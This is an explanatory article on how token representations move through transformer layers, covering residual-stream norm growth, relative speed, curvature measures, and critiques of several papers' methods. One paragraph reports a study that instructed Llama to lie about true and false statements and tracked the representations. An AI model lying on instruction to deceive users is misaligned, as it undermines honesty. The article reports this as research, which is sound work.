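# How token representations move through the layers of a language model: speed, curvature and convergence

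## What it means for a token to follow a path through the layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts text one token at a time. It gives each token a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and each layer then adds an update to that vector. A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, so a token's successive vectors trace a path with one stop per layer. Researchers measure how far the point moves at each layer, how sharply it turns and whether points from different texts draw together. They hope to learn things about the computation that they would miss by looking at any single layer.

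### From token to prediction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still common in this research. Its medium-sized version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 24 layers. Each token's starting vector comes from the embedding, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text.

Each layer consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from their states, and adds the result to the current token's vector. No other part of the model moves information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes every position separately, then adds its own output. Write h(l) for the state of a token, meaning its vector after layer l, with h(0) for the starting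 vector. The next layer computes

m = h(l) + Attention(N(h(l)), N(states of earlier tokens))

h(l+1) = m + MLP(N(m))

where N is a normalization. The step h(l+1) − h(l) is therefore exactly what the two sublayers added.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the starting vector and every sublayer's output so far, which makes 49 terms for the last state of GPT-2 medium. A sublayer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. They also point out that, setting normalization aside, the model would behave the same if one rotated the whole space together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so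 these are more natural to measure on a path.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities for the next token. So in "he walked the dog", the path for "the" starts at a vector for "the" and ends, if the model predicts well, at a vector that favors "dog".

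### Why a sublayer reads mainly the direction of the state

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed in *Layer Normalization*. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) describes LayerNorm geometrically as centering the vector and then placing it on a sphere of fixed radius. Llama models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without centering them. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) notes, RMS(αx) = αRMS(x), so any rescaling of the input cancels. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the learned scale is applied.

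A sublayer behind such a normalization receives the direction of the state and almost nothing about its length. (LayerNorm also discards whatever all coordinates have in common, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, hence "almost".)

Length still matters for the path, because the sublayer adds its output to the state as it was before normalization. If that output has length 10 and is at right angles to the state, it turns a state of length 20 by about 27 degrees and a state of length 100 by about 6. States usually grow longer with depth, so an output of the same length has less and less effect on what later sublayers read. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), which describes a detector for faulty reasoning, handles the growth by dividing each state by its length before comparing layers. This keeps only the state's direction from the origin, which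 is different from the direction in which the path travels. A state can keep pointing almost the same way while its successive steps turn sharply.

### Depth paths and sequence paths

Suppose a model with 24 layers receives "The dog barked" as three tokens. Following "barked" from h(0) to h(24) gives a depth path of 25 states. Staying at layer 12 and moving from "The" to "dog" to "barked" gives a sequence path of three states. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call these vertical and horizontal trajectories, but most papers write only "trajectory", and readers have to work out which kind is meant. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) and *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) both study sequence paths. The first uses "trajectory" for the final-layer states at successive tokens while a model writes out its reasoning. The second goes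 from sentence to sentence and collects about 40,000 such transitions from eight models.

Findings about one kind of path are weak evidence about the other. Jaca and colleagues report that nearby trajectories diverge in a way typical of chaotic systems, but they measured this on horizontal paths, across generation steps, so their result doesn't show that depth paths diverge too. Generating text applies the same network repeatedly to a changing context, whereas a depth path goes through a different map at each step because every layer has its own weights. This makes it harder to apply the concept of an attractor to depth paths, since the usual definition assumes one map that repeats.

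### Time and velocity as analogies

Papers on depth paths often treat the layer number as time. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) say explicitly that this time is notional. They fit an equation with a random term to the paths, but stress that the paths are completely deterministic. The model computes the same states whenever it is given the same prompt, apart from rounding differences between hardware runs. Any random choice of a token happens after the path has ended.

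Sarfati and colleagues use the random term to model the error in predicting the last token's next state from its current state alone. This error arises because attention also draws on the states of earlier tokens. Two prompts could have identical last-token states at layer 12 but different ones at layer 13 because their earlier words differ.

Layers are also discrete. The model computes nothing between one sublayer and the next, and although Sarfati and colleagues interpolate their paths into continuous curves, they say that the interpolated positions have no interpretive value. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) define a velocity whose magnitude is the length of the difference between two successive recorded states. This measures change per recording, not per unit of time, and the experimenter chooses how often to record. Fernando and Guitchounts record the state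 before each attention sublayer and again before each MLP, which gives 64 states for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Sarfati and colleagues record once per layer. If an MLP partly reverses the change that attention has just made, the path recorded twice per layer has a sharp turn where the path recorded once per layer has only a short step, so speeds and angles from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

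The language of motion comes partly from numerical mathematics. To approximate a curve that obeys dh/dt = f(h, t), Euler's method computes the rate of change at the current point, moves in a straight line for a short time Δ, and repeats: h(t+Δ) = h(t) + Δ·f(h(t), t). With Δ = 1, this has the same form as the update in residual networks, a family that includes transformers and whose layers add to a running vector. Chen and colleagues developed the continuous version in 2018 and called it neural ordinary differential equations. A year later, as Fernando and Guitchounts recount, Lu and colleagues described the tokens in a transformer as particles that move under external forces and forces from one another. A trained model behaves like a smooth flow only if its steps are small and neighboring layers behave similarly. The architecture guarantees neither, so whether a model behaves this way has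 to be tested empirically.

The other origin is neuroscience, where researchers who record many neurons at once often treat the joint activity as a single moving point and study its path. In the motor system, for example, activity before a movement appears to bring the population to a suitable starting state. Fernando and Guitchounts apply this approach to language models. So do Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, though they claim no correspondence to biological cognition. That caution seems right, because a neural population evolves in time and the same circuit produces its activity from one moment to the next.

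### Whose path is it?

Even among papers that follow depth, the moving point is not always the same object.

The most literal choice is to follow the last token of one prompt. Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and keep only the path of each chunk's final token, reasoning that the model predicts what comes next from that token's state alone. Fernando and Guitchounts also use the last token, in passages from Wikipedia.

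Pandey and colleagues mostly use a pooled vector, which is the average of all the prompt's token states at a given layer. They average to make prompts of different lengths comparable and to keep any single position from determining the result. Their prompts have 5 to 15 tokens. In a 15-token prompt, a change at only the last token appears in the pooled step at one fifteenth of its size, and a token with an unusually long state vector can dominate the average.

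Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, averages over a whole corpus instead. For the vocabulary entry "dog", he collects every position whose next token is "dog", such as "the" in "he walked the dog" and "her" in "she fed her dog", and averages their states at each layer. The path starts at a blend of words that tend to precede "dog" and ends at the mean state from which the model has to predict it. From 25,000 Wikipedia articles, he obtains 25,268 paths through Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers. The averages for rare words are unreliable. For a token with only five occurrences, the sampling noise at the final layer is 40% of the typical distance between different tokens, compared with 2% for tokens with more than a thousand occurrences.

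Averaging paths can change both their shape and their speed. Suppose one path in the plane goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 0), and another goes from (0, 0) to (1, −1) to (2, 0). Each makes a right-angled turn halfway, but their average goes straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0) and moves more slowly than either. An average path can never move faster than the average speed of its members, and it may be much straighter than any of them. A pooled or corpus-mean path could therefore be nearly straight even if none of the individual paths behind it is.

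Real models show a similar effect. Quemy estimated how much of a step an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) cannot account for. The estimate is about 3% for his mean paths, but the median for individual states in the same model is 17%. He attributes the gap to averaging, which removes the part of each layer's work that depends on the particular context, often the part we want to understand.

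Some results concern differences between group averages, not the path of a single state. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean state for true statements and the mean state for false ones. The difference vectors under the two instructions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated, but in later layers they rotated relative to each other until they pointed in nearly opposite directions. Yang and colleagues analyzed the paths of single prompts separately because the averages do not describe how information changes for an individual input.

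### Principal components and singular vectors

States have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so most papers reduce them to a handful with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the states vary most around their mean. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. Keeping the first few components preserves as much of the variance as that number of straight axes can.

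The usual way to compute them is singular value decomposition, which factors a table of states into perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, and a singular value for each that measures how far the data extend along it. If the data are centered, these directions are the principal components, and each component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Sarfati and colleagues don't center the states, so when a cloud of states lies far from the origin, the first singular vector points mostly toward the middle of the cloud, and the later ones describe the spread within it.

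The axes also depend on which states go into the table. Sarfati and colleagues compute 24 separate sets of directions, one after each layer. These describe each layer's cloud well but provide no single set of axes for the whole path. Fernando and Guitchounts pool all layers and use one set, so their axes mix differences between inputs with differences between layers, and the long states of late layers have the most influence. Quemy also pools the layers but first scales each layer's cloud to the same size. His 16 components keep 83% of the pooled variance, but 79% in the middle of the network, 52% at the output and 12% at layer 0. A plot of the paths on these axes therefore leaves out most of what distinguishes one token from another at the start.

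## Speed, vector length and acceleration

The simplest measurement on a depth path is how far the state moves at each layer. It can be made in the full space, without choosing axes. Fernando and Guitchounts made this measurement for Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that activations accelerate as they pass through the model. But states also grow longer with depth, and doubling the length of every state on a path doubles every step without changing anything else about the path. Dividing each step by the length of the state would show how much of the acceleration remains after accounting for this growth.

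### Four ways to describe a step

The raw speed is the length of the step, where |x| stands for the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of x:

v(l) = |h(l+1) − h(l)|

The relative speed compares this with the length of the state before the step:

r(l) = v(l) / |h(l)|

One can also ignore length and measure only the angle θ(l) between two successive states. Its cosine, which papers report as cosine similarity, is

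cos θ(l) = h(l) · h(l+1) / (|h(l)| |h(l+1)|)

A cosine of 1 means the state still points the same way, and a cosine of 0 means it has turned by 90 degrees. This angle differs from the turning angle of the path, which is the angle between successive steps.

If a state's length is multiplied by g and its direction turns by an angle θ in one step, the law of cosines relates these to its relative speed r by r² = 1 + g² − 2g cos θ. Relative speed therefore depends on both growth and rotation. A value of 0.05 can mean that the state grew by 5% without turning, or that it turned by about 3 degrees without growing.

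Acceleration is the change from one step to the next, also known as the second difference:

a(l) = [h(l+2) − h(l+1)] − [h(l+1) − h(l)] = h(l+2) − 2h(l+1) + h(l)

Acceleration in this sense is a vector, and it is nonzero even at constant speed if the steps change direction. For example, a car rounding a bend at a steady 50 km/h is accelerating. Fernando and Guitchounts use "acceleration" only for a rise in raw speed.

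### Three paths with the same growth

Suppose a state of length 100 grows by 5% at every layer. If each step points along the state, the steps have lengths of 5, 5.25, 5.51 and so on, the relative speed is always 0.05, and the state never turns. If each step is at right angles to the state, the relative speed r satisfies 1.05² = 1 + r² by Pythagoras, so r is 0.32. The first step then has a length of 32, and the state turns by about 18 degrees at every layer. In both cases the steps grow in proportion to the state, so the 32nd is about 4.5 times as long as the first.

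Even when every step is at right angles to the state, the angle between successive steps can vary. If the path stays in one plane, it forms a spiral, and successive steps differ in direction by only 18 degrees. If each step is also at right angles to all earlier steps, the path turns 90 degrees at every layer.

| | Steps along the state | Steps at right angles to the state, in one plane | Steps at right angles to the state and to all earlier steps |
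|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 32nd step ÷ length of 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Relative speed | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Angle between successive states | 0° | 18° | 18° |
| Length of a(l) ÷ v(l) | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.45 |

Plots of raw speed would show the same 4.5-fold rise for all three paths. But on the first path, every sublayer preceded by an RMSNorm receives identical input, so nothing the earlier layers added affects the later ones. On the other two paths, the input changes substantially at every layer.

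### Rising raw speed in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts used 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters each, from the WikiText-2 collection. Raw speed is nearly constant in the early layers and then rises slightly, most steeply in the final third. The MLPs consistently add longer steps than attention does.

Over the same layers, the cosine similarity between successive states goes up. The states turn less and less while the raw speed rises, so the path speeds up by one measure and slows down by the other. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model amplifies certain directions in its later layers. That may be so, but the speed would also rise and the angle fall if the states grew in length faster than the steps did. Dividing the speed by the length of the state would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but they did not do this. They mention similar preliminary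 results for Gemma 2, a Google model, without showing the data.

### Why the state grows longer

When a sublayer adds an output s to a state h, the squared length becomes

|h + s|² = |h|² + 2 h·s + |s|²

The last term is always positive, so the state grows unless s points against h strongly enough for 2 h·s to cancel it. If s and h are unrelated, h·s is close to zero, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) work through an idealized case in which the state starts at length 1 and every layer adds an output of length 1 at right angles to it. After l layers the length is √(1 + l). Raw speed is constant, but relative speed falls from 1 at the first step to 0.18 at the 32nd, where the state turns by 10 degrees.

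An untrained model resembles this case. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that normalization before each sublayer gives all the inputs the same length, so the outputs also have the same expected length at the start of training. Training can then lengthen the outputs of later sublayers by increasing their weights, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training runs, works against this.

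In trained models, the growth is often much faster than a square root. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) documented this in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the state's length grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, an almost fivefold increase. They found long stretches of exponential growth in most of the other models they tried. In the smallest models the length grew faster than exponentially, while in some EleutherAI models it fell at certain layers. They left the first token out of their averages because its length grew enormously at the beginning.

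If the outputs in GPT2-XL were uncorrelated with the state, their squared lengths would add. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that this would produce much less growth than observed, so the outputs must point partly along the state. This puts GPT2-XL somewhere between the first column of the table and the other two.

Exponential growth is surprising in a model with normalization, because a sublayer's input doesn't reflect how long the state has become, yet later sublayers must add longer and longer outputs. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers might have larger weights, or later states might contain more features, which would activate more neurons even if the input's length stayed the same. For attention, they favor larger weights, because the matrices that determine what each head adds grow at about the same rate as the outputs. The evidence for MLPs is less clear.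 Given random inputs of fixed size, the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produce outputs that grow at the observed rate, but these outputs are much longer than the real ones, and none of the MLP's weight matrices grows fast enough by itself. The share of active neurons rises exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, so the second explanation remains possible.

They guess that training produces this growth because it helps the model discard old information. Erasing a vector by adding its negative is hard without knowing the scale of the state. It is easier to add new information at 4.5% greater length, which gradually outweighs the old. This explanation also has to account for weight decay, which penalizes the larger weights that growth requires. Part of the answer may be that training code often exempts the learned scale of LayerNorm from the penalty.

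Figliolia and Millidge found evidence that a model can predict well without so much growth in the state's length. They trained models that remove the part of each layer's output that lies along the state, then scale the rest in proportion to the state's current length. In the 18-layer version, the state stayed about 120 times shorter than in an ordinary model of the same size. Training loss was lower than in the ordinary models at all five depths they tried, from 18 to 40 layers, and the gap widened with depth. The models were small (about 900 million parameters, with 150 million used for any one token), and the researchers work for Zyphra, the company that developed the method. They also added a learned gate to every layer, so some of the improvement may not come from controlling length.

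### Exponential spacing

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, tested for exponential growth in more than 30 models, using 1,200 prompts from standard benchmarks. For each token and layer they computed

α(l) = ln( |h(l)| / |h(l−1)| )

and then divided the variance of α over the layers by its squared mean. They call the result expodistance. It is zero if the length grows by the same percentage at every layer. For the square-root growth of the idealized network it would be about 1.5 over 32 layers.

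Most of the trained models had low values, but Aubry and colleagues found steps of nearly equal length in untrained models. In early training checkpoints of Pythia 12B, length grows roughly logarithmically with depth. In later checkpoints it grows roughly exponentially, especially between layers 5 and 20. This is good evidence that exponential growth comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

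It is weaker evidence about the spacing of the states, even though Aubry and colleagues call the phenomenon "exponential spacing". Their formula uses the lengths of the states, not the distances between them. All three paths in the table above would score exactly zero. Exponential growth in length implies exponentially growing steps only if the relative speed also stays constant, and in that case dividing by length removes all of the acceleration.

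Aubry and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how similar the layers are to one another. They approximate each layer by h(l+1) ≈ (I + J) h(l), where I is the identity matrix and J contains the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to the token's own state. In trained models the leading singular vectors of J are roughly aligned from layer to layer. If J were the same everywhere, with matching input and output directions u₁, u₂, ... and singular values s₁, s₂, ..., then

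h(l) = Σⱼ (1 + sⱼ)^l (uⱼ · h(0)) uⱼ

Every component would grow by a fixed percentage per layer, and a state that started along one of the directions would move in a straight line.

The alignment is an interesting finding, but the derivation has a gap. A sublayer behind a normalization gives the same output for h and for 2h, so its derivative in the direction of h is zero. The attention part of Jh is therefore zero, even though attention's actual output is not. The MLP part is nonzero only because the MLP's input also includes what attention has just added. The equation leaves out so much of the step that it can't really explain why the steps make the state longer.

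Anyone who computes speeds from saved states should also check whether the last state has already been normalized. In the setup of Aubry and colleagues, it has gone through the model's final normalization, which can change its length abruptly. A large last step may then have little to do with what the last layer added.

### Speed relative to the state

Csordás and colleagues measured relative speed directly by dividing the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the state it was added to. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The state grows rapidly with depth, while the sublayers' contributions grow more slowly. The ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers.

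They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Fernando and Guitchounts saw raw speed rise most steeply in the last third of the layers. The two studies used different texts, so their results can't be compared layer by layer. But the 70B measurements show within a single dataset how the two trends can coexist. The steps get longer, but the state vectors lengthen proportionally faster.

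Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between each contribution and the state. After the earliest layers, contributions in the first half of the network tend to point slightly against the state, and near the middle they switch to pointing slightly along it. The researchers interpret negative cosines as erasing features and positive ones as strengthening them, but warn that the cosine does not reveal any new features a layer writes at the same time.

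The sign of the cosine also affects how much the state turns and changes length at a given relative speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a contribution is 0.3 times as long as the state. If its cosine with the state is −0.3, the state shrinks by about 5% and turns by 17 degrees. If the cosine is +0.3, the state grows by 13% and turns by 15 degrees. So when contributions start to point along the state, more of each step changes the state's length and less changes its direction, and relative speed understates how much the rotation has slowed.

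Figliolia and Millidge measured total rotation across the layers by adding up the angles between successive states. In ordinary models, the total grew more slowly than the number of layers, so additional layers added less and less rotation. In their length-controlled models, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This fits their argument that long states limit the effect of later layers. They add that a sublayer can only adapt to the typical length of the states at its depth, so it rotates some tokens' states too much and others too little.

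Some models do not slow down in their second half. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, Csordás and colleagues found steadier contributions in the later layers, particularly in the 14B model. Unlike all the others they examined, the 32B model uses all of its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones.

### When a few coordinates dominate

Dividing by length does not help if a few coordinates make up most of the length. Trained transformers often have such outlier coordinates. Csordás and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2024), who proposed that the growth of the residual stream is one cause of these outliers.

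Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, one of which is 300 while the rest are around 1 in size. Its length is about 307, nearly all of it from the large coordinate. Replacing the other 4,095 coordinates with unrelated numbers of the same size turns the state by only 17 degrees and gives a raw speed of about 90. Raising only the large coordinate, from 300 to 400, gives a raw speed of 100, so by this measure changing one coordinate moves the state further than replacing all the others.

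The next sublayer may weigh these changes quite differently. Its normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and if the scale for the large coordinate is 0.01, most of the change from 300 to 400 never reaches the sublayer directly. The change still has an indirect effect, because a larger outlier increases the number by which the normalization divides the other coordinates. It would be useful to report speeds with and without the largest coordinates, or after applying the next sublayer's full normalization.

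Fernando and Guitchounts provide a partial check on the effect of outliers in Llama 3.1 8B. Across their 1,000 samples, they correlated each coordinate's value with its value at the next recording. The correlations are above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and for most coordinates they rise with depth. Because each coordinate has its own correlation, one giant value cannot create the trend. A correlation is also unaffected by any offset or change of scale that all samples share. The finding that successive states become more alike therefore does not seem to be a product of outliers. There is no such check for the rise in raw speed. Most coordinates grow in magnitude with depth, so outliers are unlikely to account for all of the rise, but they could still account for much of it.

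### Which claims of acceleration survive

In the Llama 3.1 models, raw speed rises in the later layers, but speed relative to vector length is lower in most of the second half than in the first, and the angle between successive states shrinks. The general claim that states accelerate through the model therefore does not hold for these models once speed is divided by vector length. For anything that depends on what the next sublayer reads, the paths are more accurately described as slowing down after the middle.

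At least in the Llama models, the contributions of the last few layers get longer even relative to the length of the state. This rise covers much less than the last third of the network. Qwen 3 32B may accelerate over more of its layers, since its late layers contribute more than its early ones, but it is a single model, and the evidence comes from only ten math problems.

Exponential growth in the state's length, which is common in trained models, is not evidence of acceleration in this sense. If the relative speed is constant, this growth makes the raw speed grow exponentially too, and the raw speed curve is the same whether the state turns by 18 degrees at every layer or never turns.

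## Curvature along depth

Speed does not show whether a path is straight, bends gradually or changes direction at every layer. Aubry and colleagues found that training makes the depth paths of language models more linear. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, found that depth paths are more roundabout than random ones. Both findings can be true because the two groups used different measures on different kinds of model. Interpreting either result also requires knowing how crooked a path would be if its steps were unrelated.

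### Turning angle, length-to-chord ratio and line-shape score

Write d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) for a step, and suppose the path has n steps. The turning angle φ(l) is the angle between two successive steps:

cos φ(l) = d(l) · d(l+1) / (|d(l)| |d(l+1)|)

The turning angle φ is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead, 90 degrees if it turns at a right angle and 180 degrees if it reverses. Some papers report 1 − cos φ, which is 0, 1 and 2 in these three cases. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) instead uses "curvature" for the turn from one token to the next at a fixed layer, which is a property of sequence paths.

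The length-to-chord ratio divides the total length of the path by the straight distance between its ends:

R = ( |d(0)| + |d(1)| + ... + |d(n−1)| ) / |h(n) − h(0)|

A straight path has a ratio of 1. A ratio of 2 means that the state traveled twice as far as it needed to.

The line-shape score is the same ratio after rescaling every step to length 1. Aubry and colleagues took it from Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*. If u(l) = d(l) / |d(l)| is the direction of a step, then

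S = n / |u(0) + u(1) + ... + u(n−1)|

The turning angle doesn't depend on how long the steps are, and it compares only neighboring steps, so small turning angles don't guarantee that a path ends far from where it started. A path of equal steps that stays in one plane and turns 18 degrees the same way each time is back at its starting point after 20 steps.

The length-to-chord ratio and the line-shape score don't depend on the order of the steps. A path of sixteen steps east and then sixteen north has one turn, while a path that alternates between the same steps has 31, yet both measures equal 1.41 for both paths. Long steps affect the ratio most, whereas all steps count equally in the score, however short they are. The score therefore describes a path rebuilt with steps of equal length, not the path the state took.

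### The baseline of unrelated directions

The cosine between two random directions averages 0 and typically deviates from it by 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions. The angle between them therefore typically differs from 90 degrees by about 2 degrees when D is 768 and about 1 degree when D is 4,096. If each step were unrelated to the one before, turning angles should be near 90 degrees.

If n steps have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, then by Pythagoras the chord is √n times as long as a step, so the length-to-chord ratio is n/√n = √n. For 32 steps this is about 5.7. Every step takes the state further from where it started, and no step undoes any part of another, so a ratio this large does not necessarily mean that the path doubles back.

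The ratio drops if the steps get longer, even if their directions remain unrelated. Suppose the first of 32 steps has length 1 and each later step is 20% longer than the one before, again with all steps at right angles. Then

total length = (1.2³² − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 1,704

chord = √( (1.44³² − 1) / 0.44 ) ≈ 515

and the ratio is 3.3. The path seems much straighter than before, although every turning angle is still 90 degrees. The last 11 steps make up 87% of its length, and its ratio is almost the same as that of a path with only 11 equal steps. With growth of 5% per layer, the ratio would be 5.2. A single very long step has a more drastic effect: if 31 steps have length 1 and one has length 100, the ratio is 1.3.

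Steps get longer with depth in many trained models, so comparing their length-to-chord ratios with √n would make the paths look more direct than they are. The line-shape score avoids this by rescaling every step to length 1. With this score, n steps at right angles to one another always score √n, whether they originally grew by 20% per layer or not at all.

The score still depends on the number of layers. Unrelated directions score 3.5 in a model with 12 layers and 8.9 in a model with 80. To compare models of different depths, one can convert the score into c, the average cosine over all pairs of steps, not just neighboring ones. The squared length of a sum of n unit vectors is n + n(n−1)c, which gives

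S² = n / (1 + (n−1)c)

Unrelated directions have c = 0, and a straight path has c = 1.

### How straight are the "linear" paths?

Aubry and colleagues computed line-shape scores for more than 30 models with 12 to 80 layers, including members of the Llama, Falcon, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 families. The average score was 4.25 for the trained models and 6.54 for models with random weights. Scores varied little between benchmark prompts. Aubry and colleagues describe the trained paths as having "a considerable degree of linearity".

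Averaged over the models they list, √n is about 5.8. The trained paths are therefore straighter than paths with unrelated directions, but they are nowhere near straight. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 means that 32 steps of length 1 take the state a distance of 7.5 from its starting point. Unrelated steps would take it 5.7, and steps in a straight line would take it 32. The average cosine between steps would be 0.025, which corresponds to an angle of 88.6 degrees. (This is only a rough conversion, because 4.25 is an average over models of different depths.)

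A path can have short straight stretches even if its average cosine is low. A 32-step path that turned in an entirely new direction after every two straight steps would score 4.0. The average for trained models falls between this score and that of a path that took a new direction at every layer.

The untrained models score above √n, which means that their steps partly cancel, but the reason is less clear. The final normalization, which Aubry and colleagues apply to the last state on each path, may contribute. If it makes that state much shorter, the last step points back along the path, and if it makes the state much longer, the last step points forward. For 32 layers with otherwise unrelated steps of equal length, the score would be about 7.0 if normalization shortens the state and 4.9 if it lengthens it. This single step could account for a good part of the difference between trained and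 untrained models.

The final normalization cannot be the whole explanation. Aubry and colleagues also followed Pythia 12B through its training and computed scores over windows of 11 layers, centered on layers 5, 15 and 30. The paths became straighter at these depths too, and the windows around layers 5 and 15 end long before the final normalization. So training seems to align the steps slightly.

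Gai and Zhang, who studied residual networks for image recognition, argue that weight decay indirectly limits the sum of the squared step lengths. For a given start, end and number of steps, this sum is smallest when the steps are equal and follow a straight line. A network that has to reach particular end states could then keep its weights smaller by taking a straight path.

This argument applies only partly to language models. It predicts steps of equal length, but in trained language models the steps usually get longer with depth. It also assumes that the two ends of the path are fixed, but training can move both.

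Aubry and colleagues note that image networks score from 2 to 3, lower than language models. This comparison is not very informative without the number of steps, because unrelated directions would also score between 2 and 3 in a network with four to nine steps.

### Roundabout paths in BERT

Di Sipio and colleagues studied twelve models from the BERT family. These models are encoders, in which each token receives information from the words on both sides of it, and they are trained mainly to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. Di Sipio and colleagues picked one noun or verb from each of 100 English sentences and followed it through the 6, 12 or 24 layers of each model.

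For every word, the researchers also generated 1,000 synthetic paths, which keep the lengths of the word's real steps in their original order but give each step a random direction. They compared the real and synthetic paths by counting "flat" turns of less than 80 degrees and "sharp" turns of more than 100 degrees, and by calculating the average length-to-chord ratio.

In all twelve models, most turns (between 61% and 96%) are within 10 degrees of a right angle. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never differ from a right angle by more than 10 degrees, so the synthetic paths have almost no flat or sharp turns, while the real paths have many. BERT-base has 25 flat and 20 sharp turns out of 1,100, and BERT-large has 527 flat and 106 sharp turns out of 2,300.

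The length-to-chord ratio is also higher for the real paths in all twelve models. In BERT-base it is 5.29, against 3.42 for the synthetic paths, and in BERT-large it is 10.07 against 4.72. In the base version of DeBERTa, Microsoft's variant of BERT, it is only slightly higher, at 2.71 against 2.63. The statistical tests include a thirteenth model, a small DeBERTa, whose ratio was 0.10 lower for the real paths than for the synthetic ones. This contradicts the paper's statement that every difference was significant. Di Sipio and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with every word in the opening paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, except that the small DeBERTa's ratio was 0.10 higher for the real paths.

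Local and global measures can differ, as they do in BERT-large. Flat turns outnumber sharp ones five to one, so successive steps often continue in a similar direction. Yet the chord is less than half as long as it would be with random directions, presumably because steps that are further apart partly cancel.

### What the synthetic paths leave out

The synthetic paths keep the real step lengths, so the growing-step effect cannot explain the higher ratios. This makes the paths a better baseline than √n. But they discard every relation between the directions of the steps, so they do not preserve the lengths of the states.

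The lengths of the states matter a great deal for BERT. Unlike GPT-2 and Llama, BERT and its relatives normalize the state itself after adding each sublayer's output, so the length of each state depends mostly on that layer's learned scale and offset. The steps therefore can't carry the state further and further from the origin, whereas the steps of a synthetic path can.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the state always has the same length, and each new state has a cosine of 0.8 with the previous one but is otherwise random. After 12 steps, the length-to-chord ratio is 5.6 and the average turning angle is 96 degrees. Steps of the same length in unrelated directions would give a ratio of 3.5. These two ratios are close to the 5.29 and 3.42 that Di Sipio and colleagues found for real and synthetic paths in BERT-base.

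A random path on a sphere can therefore produce about the same excess as BERT-base, so a high ratio in these models may reflect where the architecture puts its normalization rather than anything the model has learned. The match doesn't prove that BERT's paths are random, and it doesn't account for the many flat turns in BERT-large. Synthetic paths that also preserve the lengths of the states would be a much stronger test, as would real paths through untrained models.

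### Does a bent path imply a curved space?

Di Sipio and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the space of representations is itself curved. In their analogy with general relativity, attention bends a token's path as mass bends the path of light.

The experiments don't support the claim that the space is curved, because a path can bend in a flat space, as a car's path does when it turns in a level parking lot. The difference between real and synthetic paths shows only that the steps of a real path are not independent random directions, which is true of almost any structured process. The formulas for the turning angle and the length-to-chord ratio also assume a flat space, because they use its ordinary distances and angles.

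The statistical test is also flawed. It adds flat and sharp turns together, and a high total counts as evidence of curvature. A perfectly straight path, with every turn at 0 degrees, would therefore receive the highest possible total.

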